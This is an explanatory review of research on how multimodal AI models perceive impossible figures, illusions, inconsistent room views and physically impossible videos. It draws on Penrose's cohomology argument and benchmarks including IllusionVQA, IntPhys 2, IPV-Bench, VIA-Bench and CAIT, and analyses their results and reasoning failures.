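In *On the Cohomology of Impossible Figures*, which the journal *Leonardo* reprinted in 1992, Roger Penrose gave a simpler way to show what is wrong with the triangle. Stony Brook University's *The topology of impossible spaces* explains the idea by building the triangle from three identical L-shaped pieces, one for each corner. Each piece is an ordinary solid that could be at any distance, since a piece twice as large and twice as far away looks the same.

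The distances matter only where the pieces join. For the beam between corners 1 and 2 to look as it does, corner 2 must be some number of times as far from the eye as corner 1. Call that number $d_{12}$, and define $d_{23}$ and $d_{31}$ in the same way. If the corners of a real object are at distances $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, then

$$d_{12}\, d_{23}\, d_{31} = \frac{r_2}{r_1}\times\frac{r_3}{r_2}\times\frac{r_1}{r_3} = 1$$

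For an ordinary triangular frame, the ratios of each corner's distance to the previous corner's might be 1.2, 1.25 and 2/3, which multiply to 1. If the first corner is 10 metres away, the second is at 12, the third is at 15, and the last step returns to 10. In the Penrose triangle, every beam appears to recede as the eye travels round. Suppose each corner has to be 1.2 times as far away as the last. The product is $1.2^3 = 1.728$, so a corner 10 metres away would also have to be 17.28 metres away, and no object fits. Starting at a different distance doesn't help, because it rescales all the distances and leaves the ratios unchanged.

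Cohomology is a branch of mathematics that measures, among other things, how choices that fit together locally can fail to fit together as a whole. Ghrist and Ghrist (2026), in *Impossible by Degrees*, extend Penrose's idea to systems whose parts each have exactly two possible states, such as a gear that can turn either way. For example, three gears can be arranged in a ring so that each touches the other two. Touching gears turn in opposite directions, so each contact multiplies the direction by −1. Three contacts give $(-1)^3 = -1$, so the first gear would have to turn both ways at once, and the ring locks. A ring of four gears turns freely because its four contacts give $(-1)^4 = 1$.

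A closed loop isn't enough to make a figure impossible, since a picture frame has one too. Whether the figure is impossible depends crucially on the geometry of the drawing, as Sheehy (2019) points out in *The Cohomology of Impossible Figures, Revisited*.

The test also assumes that parts that look joined are joined and that beams that look straight are straight. Sculptors have built objects that look like a Penrose triangle from one viewpoint, usually by leaving a gap where two beams end at different distances but line up from where the viewer stands. Other versions use bent beams. Neither kind refutes the test, because the 1.728 applies only when both assumptions hold. The Penrose triangle is also perfectly possible as a flat pattern of lines, and *Putting order in the impossible* makes the related point that a drawing has to give the impression of a spatial object before anyone can call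 it impossible.

If the picture is a photograph of such a sculpture, "this object cannot exist" is false, and a better answer is that the beams cannot all join in the way they seem to. A model that relies on the flat pattern of lines, without working out a solid shape, will not find any contradiction. There is some evidence that models tend to rely on the flat pattern. *Tri-Bench* (Bendkhale, 2025) gave four recent models questions about triangles, sometimes with the camera tilted. Their answers matched the real triangles about 69% of the time and the triangles' flat outlines in the image about 72% of the time, even though the prompt mentioned a square border that would have let them correct for the tilt. However, the three-point gap is small, and both readings presumably give the same answer for many of these questions.

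### The first tests on impossible objects

IllusionVQA, the 2024 test by Shahgir and colleagues, contains 435 multiple-choice questions about illusions and other confusing pictures. The largest of its twelve groups, with 134 questions, covers impossible objects. Many questions in the test ask what is unusual about an image. The majority vote of three students was right on 98.51% of the impossible-object questions, compared with 55.22% for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 56.72% for Google's Gemini Pro. The researchers had left out pictures that GPT-4V could already explain, so its score may understate how well it handles impossible figures in general.

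In a separate task that required less description, Shahgir and colleagues placed two line drawings side by side and asked which was geometrically impossible. They chose the drawings from 40 impossible objects and 20 ordinary ones. The answer could be the left one, the right one, both or neither, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The students answered correctly for all 200 pictures in a sample, taking less than six seconds on each. The models were given 1,000 pictures, and the table shows their accuracy with different prompts.

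| Prompt | GPT-4V (%) | Gemini Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| With four worked examples | 46.0 | 41.8 |
| With four worked examples and written reasoning | 49.7 | 33.9 |

Worked examples helped GPT-4V but hurt Gemini Pro. Most of the harm came when the examples included reasoning, which followed a template that described both objects and called each one possible or impossible. Shahgir and colleagues then reused the examples as test questions. Neither model got all of them right, even though the prompt already contained the same image with its correct answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were relying on language and almost entirely ignoring the pictures.

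Both models scored 100% when the researchers replaced the drawings with sports cars and asked which one was a given brand, so trouble with left and right did not cause the low scores. A car's brand shows in local details such as the badge and the grille, but no such detail shows that an object is impossible.

These models are old, and in July 2024 Shahgir and colleagues added newer ones to the comprehension test but not to the side-by-side task. On impossible objects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.93% and GPT-4o 63.43%, both less than ten points above GPT-4V. On illusions of size, GPT-4o scored 93.47% after seeing four examples, well above the students' 63.04%. The VLMBias results suggest that models can answer questions about famous illusions from memory. For impossible objects, the nearest equivalent would be recognising the particular figure.

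### Two views that cannot show the same room

A contradiction between parts can also arise across two pictures. When a camera moves through a still room, geometry determines exactly how the furniture's appearance changes from one photograph to the next. If one chair turns by a different amount from everything else, each photograph may look fine on its own, but no single arrangement of the room fits both.

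Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, built a test from such pairs. They started with three views of the same realistic computer-generated interior and chose an object visible in all of them. They erased the object from the second view, had a program fill in the background, and pasted in the object as it appeared in the third view. They then paired the first view with the altered second view. An automatic procedure produced more than 10,000 pairs, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 615. In each pair, letters marked the objects in the first view, and the task was to name the object that was geometrically inconsistent between the two views.

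People were right 84.8% of the time, against 7.9% for random guessing. The best model, GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B 27.6%. GPT-5 did worse with more reasoning, scoring 30.2% on its high setting. Combining the votes of all the models gave only 35.0%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may score higher.

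Even those figures overstate how well some of the models detect inconsistencies. As a control, Khangaonkar and colleagues showed four of the models the original second view, in which nothing was wrong, and counted how often they picked the object that had been altered in the test version. Random guessing should again give 7.9%, but GPT-5 picked that object 13.7% of the time and Qwen3-VL 8B 22.0%. The researchers suspect that the models tend to pick the same kinds of object that the researchers' own rules selected for alteration. Compared with this control, the inconsistency raised GPT-5's score by about 20 percentage points and Qwen's by less than 6.

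A model might also find the altered object by noticing traces of the cutting and pasting. To test this, the researchers cut an object out and pasted it back unchanged, which leaves the traces without creating an inconsistency. GPT-5 picked that object 15.1% of the time, hardly more often than when nothing had changed. When they pasted every object in the scene back, so that traces were everywhere, its score on the main task fell only from 34.2% to 30.2%. Larger traces did help GPT-5 find the object, and it scored 48.0% when the patch of repaired background around the object was much bigger.

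The models' errors seem more likely to come from failing to perceive the objects' positions, or to compare them, than from prior override. Models often failed on the same pairs but seldom chose the same wrong object, whereas nearly all of them say a five-legged dog has four legs. A learned prior favors no obvious wrong answer for these pairs.

Some of the task may not require two views, because some of the pasted objects lean or hover in a way that looks odd in a single picture. Khangaonkar and colleagues separated these from objects that stand normally. People scored 86.3% on the odd-looking objects and 80.1% on the others, while GPT-5 on its low setting scored 35.3% and 30.4%. People therefore seem to succeed mostly by comparing the views. The researchers' detailed table shows higher scores for distant objects than for close ones in only ten of twenty model settings, although they write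 that most models do much better with distant objects.

Models scored higher on a larger set made from real footage of places such as parks, malls and gyms. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 57.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.9% and GPT-5 52.4%. Those scenes have fewer marked objects, which raises the score expected from random guessing to 18.4%, and there is no human score for comparison.

Training on the computer-generated pairs raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL from 24.7% to 69.2% on rooms it had not seen before. That makes it unlikely that the pictures are too small or blurred for the encoder to capture what matters. The model gained only one or two points on other tests of three-dimensional understanding, so it may mostly have learned this particular task.

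This weakness matters in practice because developers use multimodal models to score the output of video generators. Khangaonkar and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the original and altered pairs as though they were frames from two videos. It rated the original higher 50.1% of the time, no better than chance.

### Checking the geometry or recalling the picture

No textbook contains the pairs of rooms, so a model cannot recall the answer. But the Penrose triangle is on many web pages, usually next to the word "impossible", so a model that calls it impossible may have compared the beams or only recognised the drawing. A model can also mistake one drawing for another. Shahgir and colleagues saw GPT-4V mistake an impossible cube for a Necker cube, a wire-frame cube that people can see as facing either of two ways.

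To tell the two apart, a tester can show a picture that resembles a famous illusion but has nothing odd about it. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, made a look-alike for each of ten well-known illusions. He paired the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, with a plain duck, and Shepard's impossible elephant with an elephant that has ordinary legs. He asked eight models the same plain question about both pictures in each pair, such as how many legs the elephant has.

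GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini were the best at recognising the real illusions, but each also described most of the look-alikes as illusions, which suggests that they were matching the pictures to famous ones rather than examining them. Some models even reported illusions in very simple pictures that Ullman had included only to check basic competence. When he began each question with "In the following visual illusion", the three models treated all or nearly all the look-alikes as illusions. This is weaker evidence against the models, because the question falsely called the look-alikes illusions and a cooperative reader might go along with it.

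Ten pictures is a small sample, and only the elephant involves an impossible figure. A fuller test might redraw the Penrose triangle so that one beam visibly passes behind another without touching it. The object would then be possible, and a model that still labeled it impossible would probably be relying on the drawing's resemblance to the famous version.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this sort on 27 classic illusions of size, colour and orientation, none of them an impossible figure. One is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The researchers drew altered versions in which the lines really do differ, by ten different amounts. They also removed the arrowheads from both the original and the altered versions, leaving plain lines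 with nothing famous about them. A model's answer counted as correct only if it got both a question ("Are the lines the same length?") and its reverse ("Are they different?") right. The table gives results over all the illusions for five of the fifteen models.

| Model | Classic illusion (%) | Altered illusion (%) | Classic, illusion removed (%) | Altered, illusion removed (%) | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
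| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.69 | 23.14 | 88.97 | 30.34 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |

GPT-5's fall from 91.72% to 4.45% closely matches GPT-4.1's in VLMBias. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 both average about 48% over the two kinds of picture, but they behave quite differently.

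The ratio $R$ compares the drop in accuracy with and without the illusion. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$R = \frac{|\text{classic} - \text{altered}|\ \text{with the illusion}}{|\text{classic} - \text{altered}|\ \text{without it}}$$

For GPT-5, $R$ is 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97. Sun and colleagues read values well above 1 as memory overriding sight, values near 1 as competition between the two, and low values as weak vision. High values point to memory, but low values are ambiguous. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an $R$ of 0.13 and does badly on nearly everything, while Haiku 4.5 has an $R$ of 0.23 and did best of the fifteen models on the altered illusions.

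Memory also explains only part of GPT-5's errors. When the illusion was removed from the altered pictures, leaving no famous figure to recall, the model was still right on only 52.24% of them. With the familiar pattern present, it got almost all of them wrong. The study's results by size of alteration are hard to interpret because accuracy on the pictures without the illusion fell as the alteration grew, even though a bigger difference should be easier to see.

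Individual illusions give clearer evidence of recall. According to the appendix by Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged 94% of the unequal lines in the Müller-Lyer set when they were shown without arrowheads. With arrowheads, it was right on 1% of the unequal lines and 100% of the equal ones. It could detect the difference in length, but the familiar arrowheads triggered the textbook answer that the lines are equal. If the arrowheads had misled it as they mislead people, it would have called the equal lines unequal. Qwen3-VL-235B was right on 99% of the unequal lines with arrowheads and 32% without, so the same illusion can affect two models in opposite ways.

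The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by what was visible. On the altered size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, which Sun and colleagues take as proof that it could detect the differences all along. But on the unaltered size illusions its accuracy fell from 98.35% to 14.05%, lowering the average of the two scores from about 50% to 40%. The instruction made GPT-5 answer "different" far more often but no better at distinguishing equal from unequal figures when the illusion was present. With the illusion removed, its accuracy on the equal figures stayed at 100% under the same instruction.

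## Physically impossible events in video

A single picture of a floating piano is enough to show a violation of gravity, but a video can break a physical law even when every frame looks ordinary. In that case, a model can find the problem only by comparing frames, as it would have to compare two photographs of one room that each look normal but contradict each other. In a video, the contradiction may be spread over hundreds of frames.

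Suppose a ball rolls across a table at one metre per second and passes behind a screen half a metre wide. It should reappear after about half a second, but it never does. An early frame of a ball beside a screen looks normal, and so does a later frame of a screen on a table. To notice that something is wrong, the viewer has to remember that the ball went behind the screen and estimate when it should reappear. The ball could still have stopped behind the screen, so the event becomes impossible only when someone lifts the screen and nothing is there. That frame also looks normal on its own, because it shows just an empty table.

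Three different errors can lead a model to the same wrong answer. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) had to lengthen their clips for *IntPhys 2* because Google's interface for its Gemini models kept only one frame per second. At that rate, a ball that crosses the table in under a second might not appear in any frame. If the frames do show the ball, the model may lose track of it behind the screen. Or, in a prior override, it may detect that the ball has vanished but still call the event possible because objects in its training videos hardly ever vanish.

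Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, describe a case from GRASP, a 2023 collection of simulated clips. A yellow ball disappears behind a wooden block, and a white ball later rolls out. A model called this plausible. That answer is wrong under GRASP's labels, although a white ball could have been behind the block all along.

### The violation-of-expectation method

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so developmental psychologists measure how long babies look at events. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a baby sees a possible event and a matched impossible one. If the baby looks longer at the impossible event, the researchers take this as a sign that the baby expected something else. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and colleagues used this method to argue that five-month-olds expect hidden objects to continue to exist. A baby might also look longer because one event is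 more interesting. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) explains that experimenters reduce this problem by first running trials that get the baby used to the scene.

For models, researchers make pairs of clips that are identical apart from one impossible event. They can ask a multimodal model whether a clip is possible, which gives a stated judgement. With a model trained to predict video, such as Meta's V-JEPA, they can measure surprise instead. V-JEPA produces no text. It takes in the first few frames, predicts the vectors that its encoder will produce for the next ones, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from the actual vectors. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair as

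$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

where $E$ is the average prediction error over a clip. If the error is 0.52 for the impossible clip and 0.50 for the possible one, $S$ is 0.02, and any positive value counts as correct. Guessing would be right half the time.

A model's stated judgements can disagree with its surprise for several reasons. Comparing surprise within a pair only requires a difference between the two clips, while judging a single clip requires a fixed standard. A possible clip full of blowing leaves may be harder to predict than an impossible one in a still room. Bordes and colleagues found that predictive models did at best slightly better than chance on pairs and were closer to chance when classifying single clips. *PhysVista* (2026) tests multimodal models on both kinds of task, rating one clip from 1 to 5 and choosing between two. A multimodal model may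 also encode that something is odd without using that information in its answer, much as the probed model in the VLMBias study encoded a fifth leg but still answered "four".

A video model's prediction error can also be high for reasons other than an impossible event. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examined filmed events in which an object impossibly leaves a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's prediction error followed the amount of motion in the clip, not the moment people rated as surprising.

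They then tested what the model predicts for a hidden ball. They drew two versions of a scene that differed only inside a hidden strip, where the ball either kept moving or vanished. The model had to predict the strip's contents from the rest of the clip, and the researchers checked which version its prediction resembled more. For one large version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was closer to "ball present" in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared from view and in none of them 0.27 seconds later. (A weak trace of the ball remained in the vectors, and the model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in its training.)

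The same model scores 84.2% on the original IntPhys test from 2018, which relies heavily on hidden objects. Extra training on scenes with a ball in a box raised the score to 93.3%, but so did extra training without boxes. A high score on IntPhys is therefore poor evidence that a model tracks hidden objects.

To find the source of the surprise within each clip, Xu and Cai marked when and where the violation became visible and calculated $S$ for those patches alone. On 150 pairs, an early version of their model was right by both measures 47 times, by the local measure alone 24 times, by the whole-clip measure alone 19 times, and by neither 60 times. The two measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the model was right on fewer than half the pairs by each measure, and the disagreement shrank to about 11% by the end of training. The difference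 was clearer for a model that other researchers had trained on video from young children's head cameras. On clips about continuous motion, it scored about 80% when measured over the whole picture, but 54% when measured over only the region of the violation.

### Impossible Videos

*Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025) introduced IPV-Bench, a test for multimodal models that covers much more than hidden objects. It sorts impossible events into four classes and 14 categories. A half-eaten cookie that grows back breaks a physical law, and a horse that gradually goes from four legs to eight breaks a biological one. The geographical class includes snow in Singapore, and the social class includes a programmer eating a keyboard. These last two events are bizarre but not strictly impossible, so they are more like the five-legged dog than the vanishing ball.

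The researchers wrote 260 descriptions of such events, with help from language models and 15 volunteers, and gave them to ten video generators. They added 155 generated clips from the internet. Annotators removed clips that were blurred, flickering or not actually impossible, which left 902. The generators often produced the normal event instead, so much of their output was unusable. Mochi 1, the best of them, made a clear clip of the requested event only 37.3% of the time. The test also includes 650 real videos for comparison.

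The questions come in three formats. A judgement question asks whether AI generated the video. A multiple-choice question offers five descriptions of what is impossible, so guessing scores 20% on average. An open question asks the model to explain what is impossible or unusual, and a model judge scores the answer against a human annotator's explanation. The table gives the multiple-choice score and then the open-question score, both in per cent, for five of the nine models.

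| Class | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 76.7 / 58.2 | 80.5 / 48.5 | 82.8 / 37.7 | 69.1 / 32.8 | 23.0 / 13.3 |
| Biological | 83.8 / 75.5 | 90.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 57.2 | 75.8 / 56.3 | 34.6 / 29.7 |
| Social | 84.5 / 64.9 | 89.2 / 59.3 | 90.5 / 51.3 | 75.0 / 48.3 | 31.8 / 16.9 |
| Geographical | 92.0 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 65.3 | 90.8 / 51.4 | 75.9 / 53.0 | 24.1 / 25.9 |

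On samples of 100 questions, people scored 94.0% on multiple choice and 82.7% on open questions. The models' open-question scores need some caution, because Bai and colleagues give GPT-4o an overall score of 49.1%, which can't be an average of its class scores when all of them are higher.

Physical impossibilities were the hardest class for all nine models in both formats. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because more of them require reasoning across time. Their annotators marked whether each event was recognisable from the scene itself or only from how the scene changed, and every model did worse on the latter. GPT-4o's multiple-choice score, for example, was 75.6% on those events, compared with 90.6% on events recognisable from the scene itself.

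The multiple-choice scores look high partly because models can work out some of the answers from the questions alone. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the physics questions without the videos, and it answered 51.2% correctly. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 46%. With the videos, GPT-4o scored 76.7%, about 25 points higher than without them. The open questions are the better measure, despite the problem with the averages, because they have no options that could reveal the answer.

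### IntPhys 2 and later tests

IntPhys 2, by Bordes and colleagues, is closer to the infant experiments. Its 1,416 computer-rendered clips test the principles that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through each other. In every clip, the object is out of view for a time, sometimes because the camera turns away and back.

The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, and a brick blocks the path in two of the clips. When the brick is there, the ball should bounce off it and can't roll straight through. When the path is clear, the ball can roll straight on but can't suddenly turn. A model that judges only by the ball's course, or only by whether there is a brick, therefore gets half the answers right, the same as guessing.

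| | Type of score | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) | Original IntPhys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stated judgement | 53.75 | 53.19 | n/a |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stated judgement | 55.63 | 56.10 | 56.39 |
| V-JEPA | Surprise | 53.75 | 54.65 | 98.30 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Surprise | 57.51 | 56.40 | 87.22 |
| People | Rating from 1 to 4 | 96.44 | 92.44 | n/a |

The main-set scores overstate the models' performance because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Human scores come from a majority vote of three people, who had first watched ten clips of physically possible events to get used to the simulator. The models were not shown these clips first because they could not process that many videos at once. V-JEPA's drop from 98.30% to 53.75% may come from the longer periods for which objects stay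 hidden, the moving cameras or the more realistic scenes. *IntPhys* (2018) reports that on the original test's simpler clips, both people and models made more mistakes when the impossible event happened out of sight.

Some newer open models do no better. Wang and colleagues tested four, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-8B, and all scored between 48% and 50.1% on IntPhys 2. InternVL3.5-8B accepted 98.6% of the possible clips but recognized only 1.2% of the impossible ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data that mostly shows normal physics, which would make the error a prior override.

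Qwen3-VL seems to have a different problem. It answered "impossible" for 23.9% of the impossible clips, but also for 24.1% of the possible ones. A model that detected violations but usually discounted them should still answer "impossible" somewhat more often for the impossible clips. Qwen3-VL didn't, so it probably failed to detect the violations, and making it more likely to answer "impossible" would add false alarms without helping it tell the two kinds of clip apart. These are fairly small models, so their results don't show how the largest models of late 2026 would do.

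The highest score comes from a method that involves no reasoning about physics. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used four networks trained only on still images. They averaged each network's vectors for a frame into a single point, so a video became a path through a high-dimensional space. They measured how sharply the path bends and how unevenly it moves, and in each pair of clips picked the one with the less regular path as the impossible one. Combining the four networks gave 93.3% on IntPhys 2, close to the human score, though people had the harder task of judging clips one at a time.

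Internò and colleagues call the link between these paths and physical plausibility purely statistical. They also compared one network's signal with recordings of human brain activity. The brain signal stayed high while objects were out of sight, which fits the idea that people keep track of hidden objects, but the network's signal fell almost to zero. Apparently a method can do very well on IntPhys 2 without any memory of what is behind the screen. The sets of four should keep a method that responds only to the ball's course near 50%, so the impossible clips must have some irregularity of their own, which could be the violation itself or a side effect of how the developers rendered it.

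### Visual artefacts

Video generators leave traces such as flicker and warped textures, so a model might call a generated clip impossible because of these artefacts rather than the physics. This problem affects the judgement task in IPV-Bench, where models decide whether a clip was made by AI, because artefacts are good evidence for the answer. Video-LLaVA got 72.7% of those questions right but only 26.8% of the multiple-choice ones, barely above guessing. A model can apparently recognise generated video without understanding what is impossible in it.

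Motamed and colleagues built ImplausiBench, a test that controls for part of this. They took 150 real videos and had generators make an implausible version of each from the same first frame, though artefacts could still distinguish the generated clips from the real ones. They asked each model whether the events looked real or implausible, and why, and human annotators checked the explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 100% of the real clips and 41.3% of the implausible ones, and GPT-4o on 84.7% and 32.7%. The models' main error was accepting impossible events as normal, whereas if artefacts were driving their answers, they should have rejected far more of the generated clips.

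Artefacts are a more serious worry for models trained on this kind of material. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-NeXT labelled 10.0% of the implausible clips as implausible. After standard fine-tuning on a mix of real and generated clips, it labelled 83.3% of them correctly but explained only 34.0% correctly. It may have learned to recognise generated video. It may also have learned to answer "implausible" more often in general, since it now gave that label to 54.7% of the real clips. The researchers' own method, which adds information about how objects move, got 84.0% of the labels and 52.7% of the explanations right.

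A better control is to make both clips with the same software, as IntPhys 2 and GRASP do. Most models score near chance on both benchmarks, as one would expect if artefacts had helped them elsewhere. But IntPhys 2 also requires more memory, which could explain its low scores instead. Bordes and colleagues also tested sensitivity to irrelevant detail by rendering five sets of clips three times with tiny differences, such as in the movement of clouds. People could hardly tell the versions apart, but the models' answers could change between them.

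Another option is to use only generated clips and ask how well each one obeys a particular physical law. *PhyGround* (2026) compares ratings by Gemini 3.1 Pro with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. People rated the fall of a thrown frisbee in one clip 1.0 for gravity, but Gemini gave it a 5. In another clip, two steel balls collide and come to rest, which people rated 4.7 and Gemini rated 1. Gemini gave a third clip the lowest score, citing "severe clipping and morphing of solid objects", but people saw no objects overlapping. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur, but they include both missed violations and false alarms.

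## How the chain of reasoning fails

Gemini cited "severe clipping" in a video where people saw no objects overlapping. A reader of a chain of thought can see which statements about the picture the answer rests on, but it is much harder to tell whether a false one came from misperception or from prior override. VIA-Bench and CAIT, two tests from 2026 with published traces, seem to disagree on this point. VIA-Bench attributes most errors to misperception, while CAIT attributes errors to a bias towards common sense.

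### VIA-Bench

Hou and colleagues wrote the 1,004 multiple-choice questions in VIA-Bench as if the pictures were ordinary. For example, "How many fingers are in the image?" doesn't hint that the hand is odd. Each question also includes the option "Not sure", which is never correct. The pictures fall into six categories, and the anomalies are mainly hands and feet with too many or too few fingers or toes. The table shows the percentage of answers that a model judged correct. GPT-4 Turbo received the questions without the pictures, so its column is a blind baseline.

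| Category | People | Gemini 3 Pro | o3 | GPT-4 Turbo, no picture | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual anomalies | 87.45 | 44.49 | 22.01 | 2.85 | 28.45 |
| Colour illusions | 85.57 | 56.82 | 51.74 | 25.87 | 28.36 |
| Odd one out in a repeating pattern | 96.58 | 83.76 | 36.75 | 35.04 | 23.08 |
| Misleading perspective, mirrors and the like | 91.47 | 67.91 | 67.75 | 24.81 | 32.56 |
| Geometric and spatial illusions | 98.75 | 89.88 | 92.35 | 61.11 | 29.63 |
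| Apparent motion | 100.00 | 99.36 | 90.51 | 87.95 | 32.69 |

People averaged 93.30%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.23%. Gemini's average combines the judge's scores with those from a simple text-matching program, under which the same answers on apparent motion scored only 69.87%. With the judge's scores alone, Gemini would average about 73.7%. All the models were available by November 2025, so newer ones may do better.

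Models can score high on apparent motion, as they do here, without examining the image, because the question is whether the image is moving and a model that knows it has received a still image already has the answer. The geometric category mixes impossible figures, such as the Penrose triangle, with questions about parallel lines and equal lengths, so its scores are weak evidence of how models handle impossible figures.

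On the anomalies, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 44%, half the human score. The ten reasoning models in the results all scored below the 28.45% expected from random choice, and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 2.26%. These models favour wrong options, probably "five" for a six-fingered hand. Some of the shortfall may also come from "Not sure" answers, which always count as wrong.

On the odd-one-out pictures, o3 scored above chance but 60 points below people. Poor perception is the more likely explanation for those errors, because a model can't tell from common knowledge which teddy bear in a grid has the odd bow tie.

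### CAIT

*Evaluating the encoding competence of visual language models using uncommon actions* (Ling, 2026) describes the project that became CAIT, a test of familiar actions with the roles reversed, such as a rabbit dragging a tiger. The project used only verbs for which swapping the subject and object changes the meaning of the sentence, such as "chase" but not "play with". A language model wrote pairs of normal and reversed sentences, a person selected the usable ones, and an image generator drew the reversed scenes.

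CAIT has 400 scenes. For each one, the model chooses between two captions that differ only in who does what, such as "a little boy is guiding a parent" and "a parent is guiding a little boy", so recognising the boy and the parent doesn't help it choose. Ling checked this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and the right and wrong captions both had an average score of 0.295.

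Five people had an average accuracy of 0.948 and took less than four seconds per question. Proprietary models scored up to 0.88. Open instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, scored between 0.33 and 0.48 when told to reply with just a letter.

Ling describes those open models as performing at chance, but most of that range is clearly below it. Someone tossing a coin for 400 two-way questions would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

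$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

so about 95% of coin-tossers would score between 0.45 and 0.55. A score of 0.48 is consistent with guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.380 is nearly five standard deviations too low. A model with no information about the roles and no preference between the captions would not do this, so the low scores point to a systematic pull towards the ordinary caption. The pull also varies with the subject. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.500 on scenes with two animals and 0.297 on scenes with two people, which Ling attributes to strong expectations about how people behave.

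*Seeing What Is Actually There* found that models often followed prior knowledge instead of the image in counting and in many of its other subject areas, especially fashion. However, the prompt in its main setting states the usual fact, which may encourage these errors.

### Six failures in written reasoning

A model can reason soundly from a misread picture. VIA-Bench includes a colour-vision plate whose dots form the number 52, and the options are 25, 9, 52 and "Not sure". Gemini 2.5 Pro read the number as 29. It ruled out 25 and 52 because both contain a 5, noted that 29 was not on the list, and chose 9 because that digit is part of 29. Given the misreading, ruling out 25 and 52 was valid. The choice of 9 was weaker, because a reading that matches none of the options suggests a mistake, and a careful person would have looked again. Prior override probably doesn't explain the misreading,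 since common knowledge doesn't favour 29.

A model can also invent visual details to support a wrong answer. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chair floats in mid-air above a coffee table and the model is asked where the chair is. In about 87.5% of the sampled traces, the model placed it on the floor. In one of these, it described the chair as "resting on its legs atop the patterned rug" and added that its base was visible on the floorboards. In the other 12.5%, it reported that the legs touched neither rug nor floor and answered correctly. The answer follows from the description in both cases, but the wrong answer rests on a false description. The invented details make that answer more persuasive to anyone who can't see the picture.

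In some traces, the model makes the right observation and then abandons it. One CAIT picture shows a woman and a boy running hand in hand, and the correct caption says the boy is guiding the parent. InternVL3.5-8B wrote that the boy was slightly ahead, but then reasoned that parents typically lead children and concluded that the woman was guiding him. Relying on what parents typically do would be reasonable if the picture were unclear, and this one may be, since being slightly ahead doesn't settle who is guiding whom. Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern in VIA-Bench, where models extracted the right information, expressed doubt and fell back on common knowledge.

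Given a picture meant to show a toy mouse swatting a cat, Gemma 3 12B called the scene "physically impossible" and chose the caption in which the cat swats the mouse. Toys can't swat, but it doesn't follow that a picture can't show one doing so. The inference would be valid if pictures showed only possible events, but they don't, and CAIT's image generator had instructions to draw scenes that were "impossible in logic". In its trace, the model also described the toy as stationary and the cat's paw as extended, so it may have misread the picture as well.

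Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same steps without making progress. On the colour-vision plate, Qwen3-VL-30B wrote "wait" more than a dozen times while it kept returning to 25. It finally gave 25 as its answer, reasoning that this is often the answer for plates of this type. With a grid of teddy bears, the same model identified the odd one but kept checking until it reached its output limit without answering. InternVL3.5-8B reached its limit in the same way on a question about parallel lines.

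A model can reason to the right answer and then give the wrong one. Another CAIT picture shows a man on a bicycle and a girl walking beside him, holding a rope tied to the handlebars. InternVL3.5-8B rejected option A, in which a father guides a girl on a bike, because the girl wasn't on the bike. It wrote that the answer "must be Option B" and then ended with "Final Answer: A". Ling attributes the switch to the language prior returning at the last step, but a simple slip in writing the letter would produce the same output.

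### CAIT's four error modes

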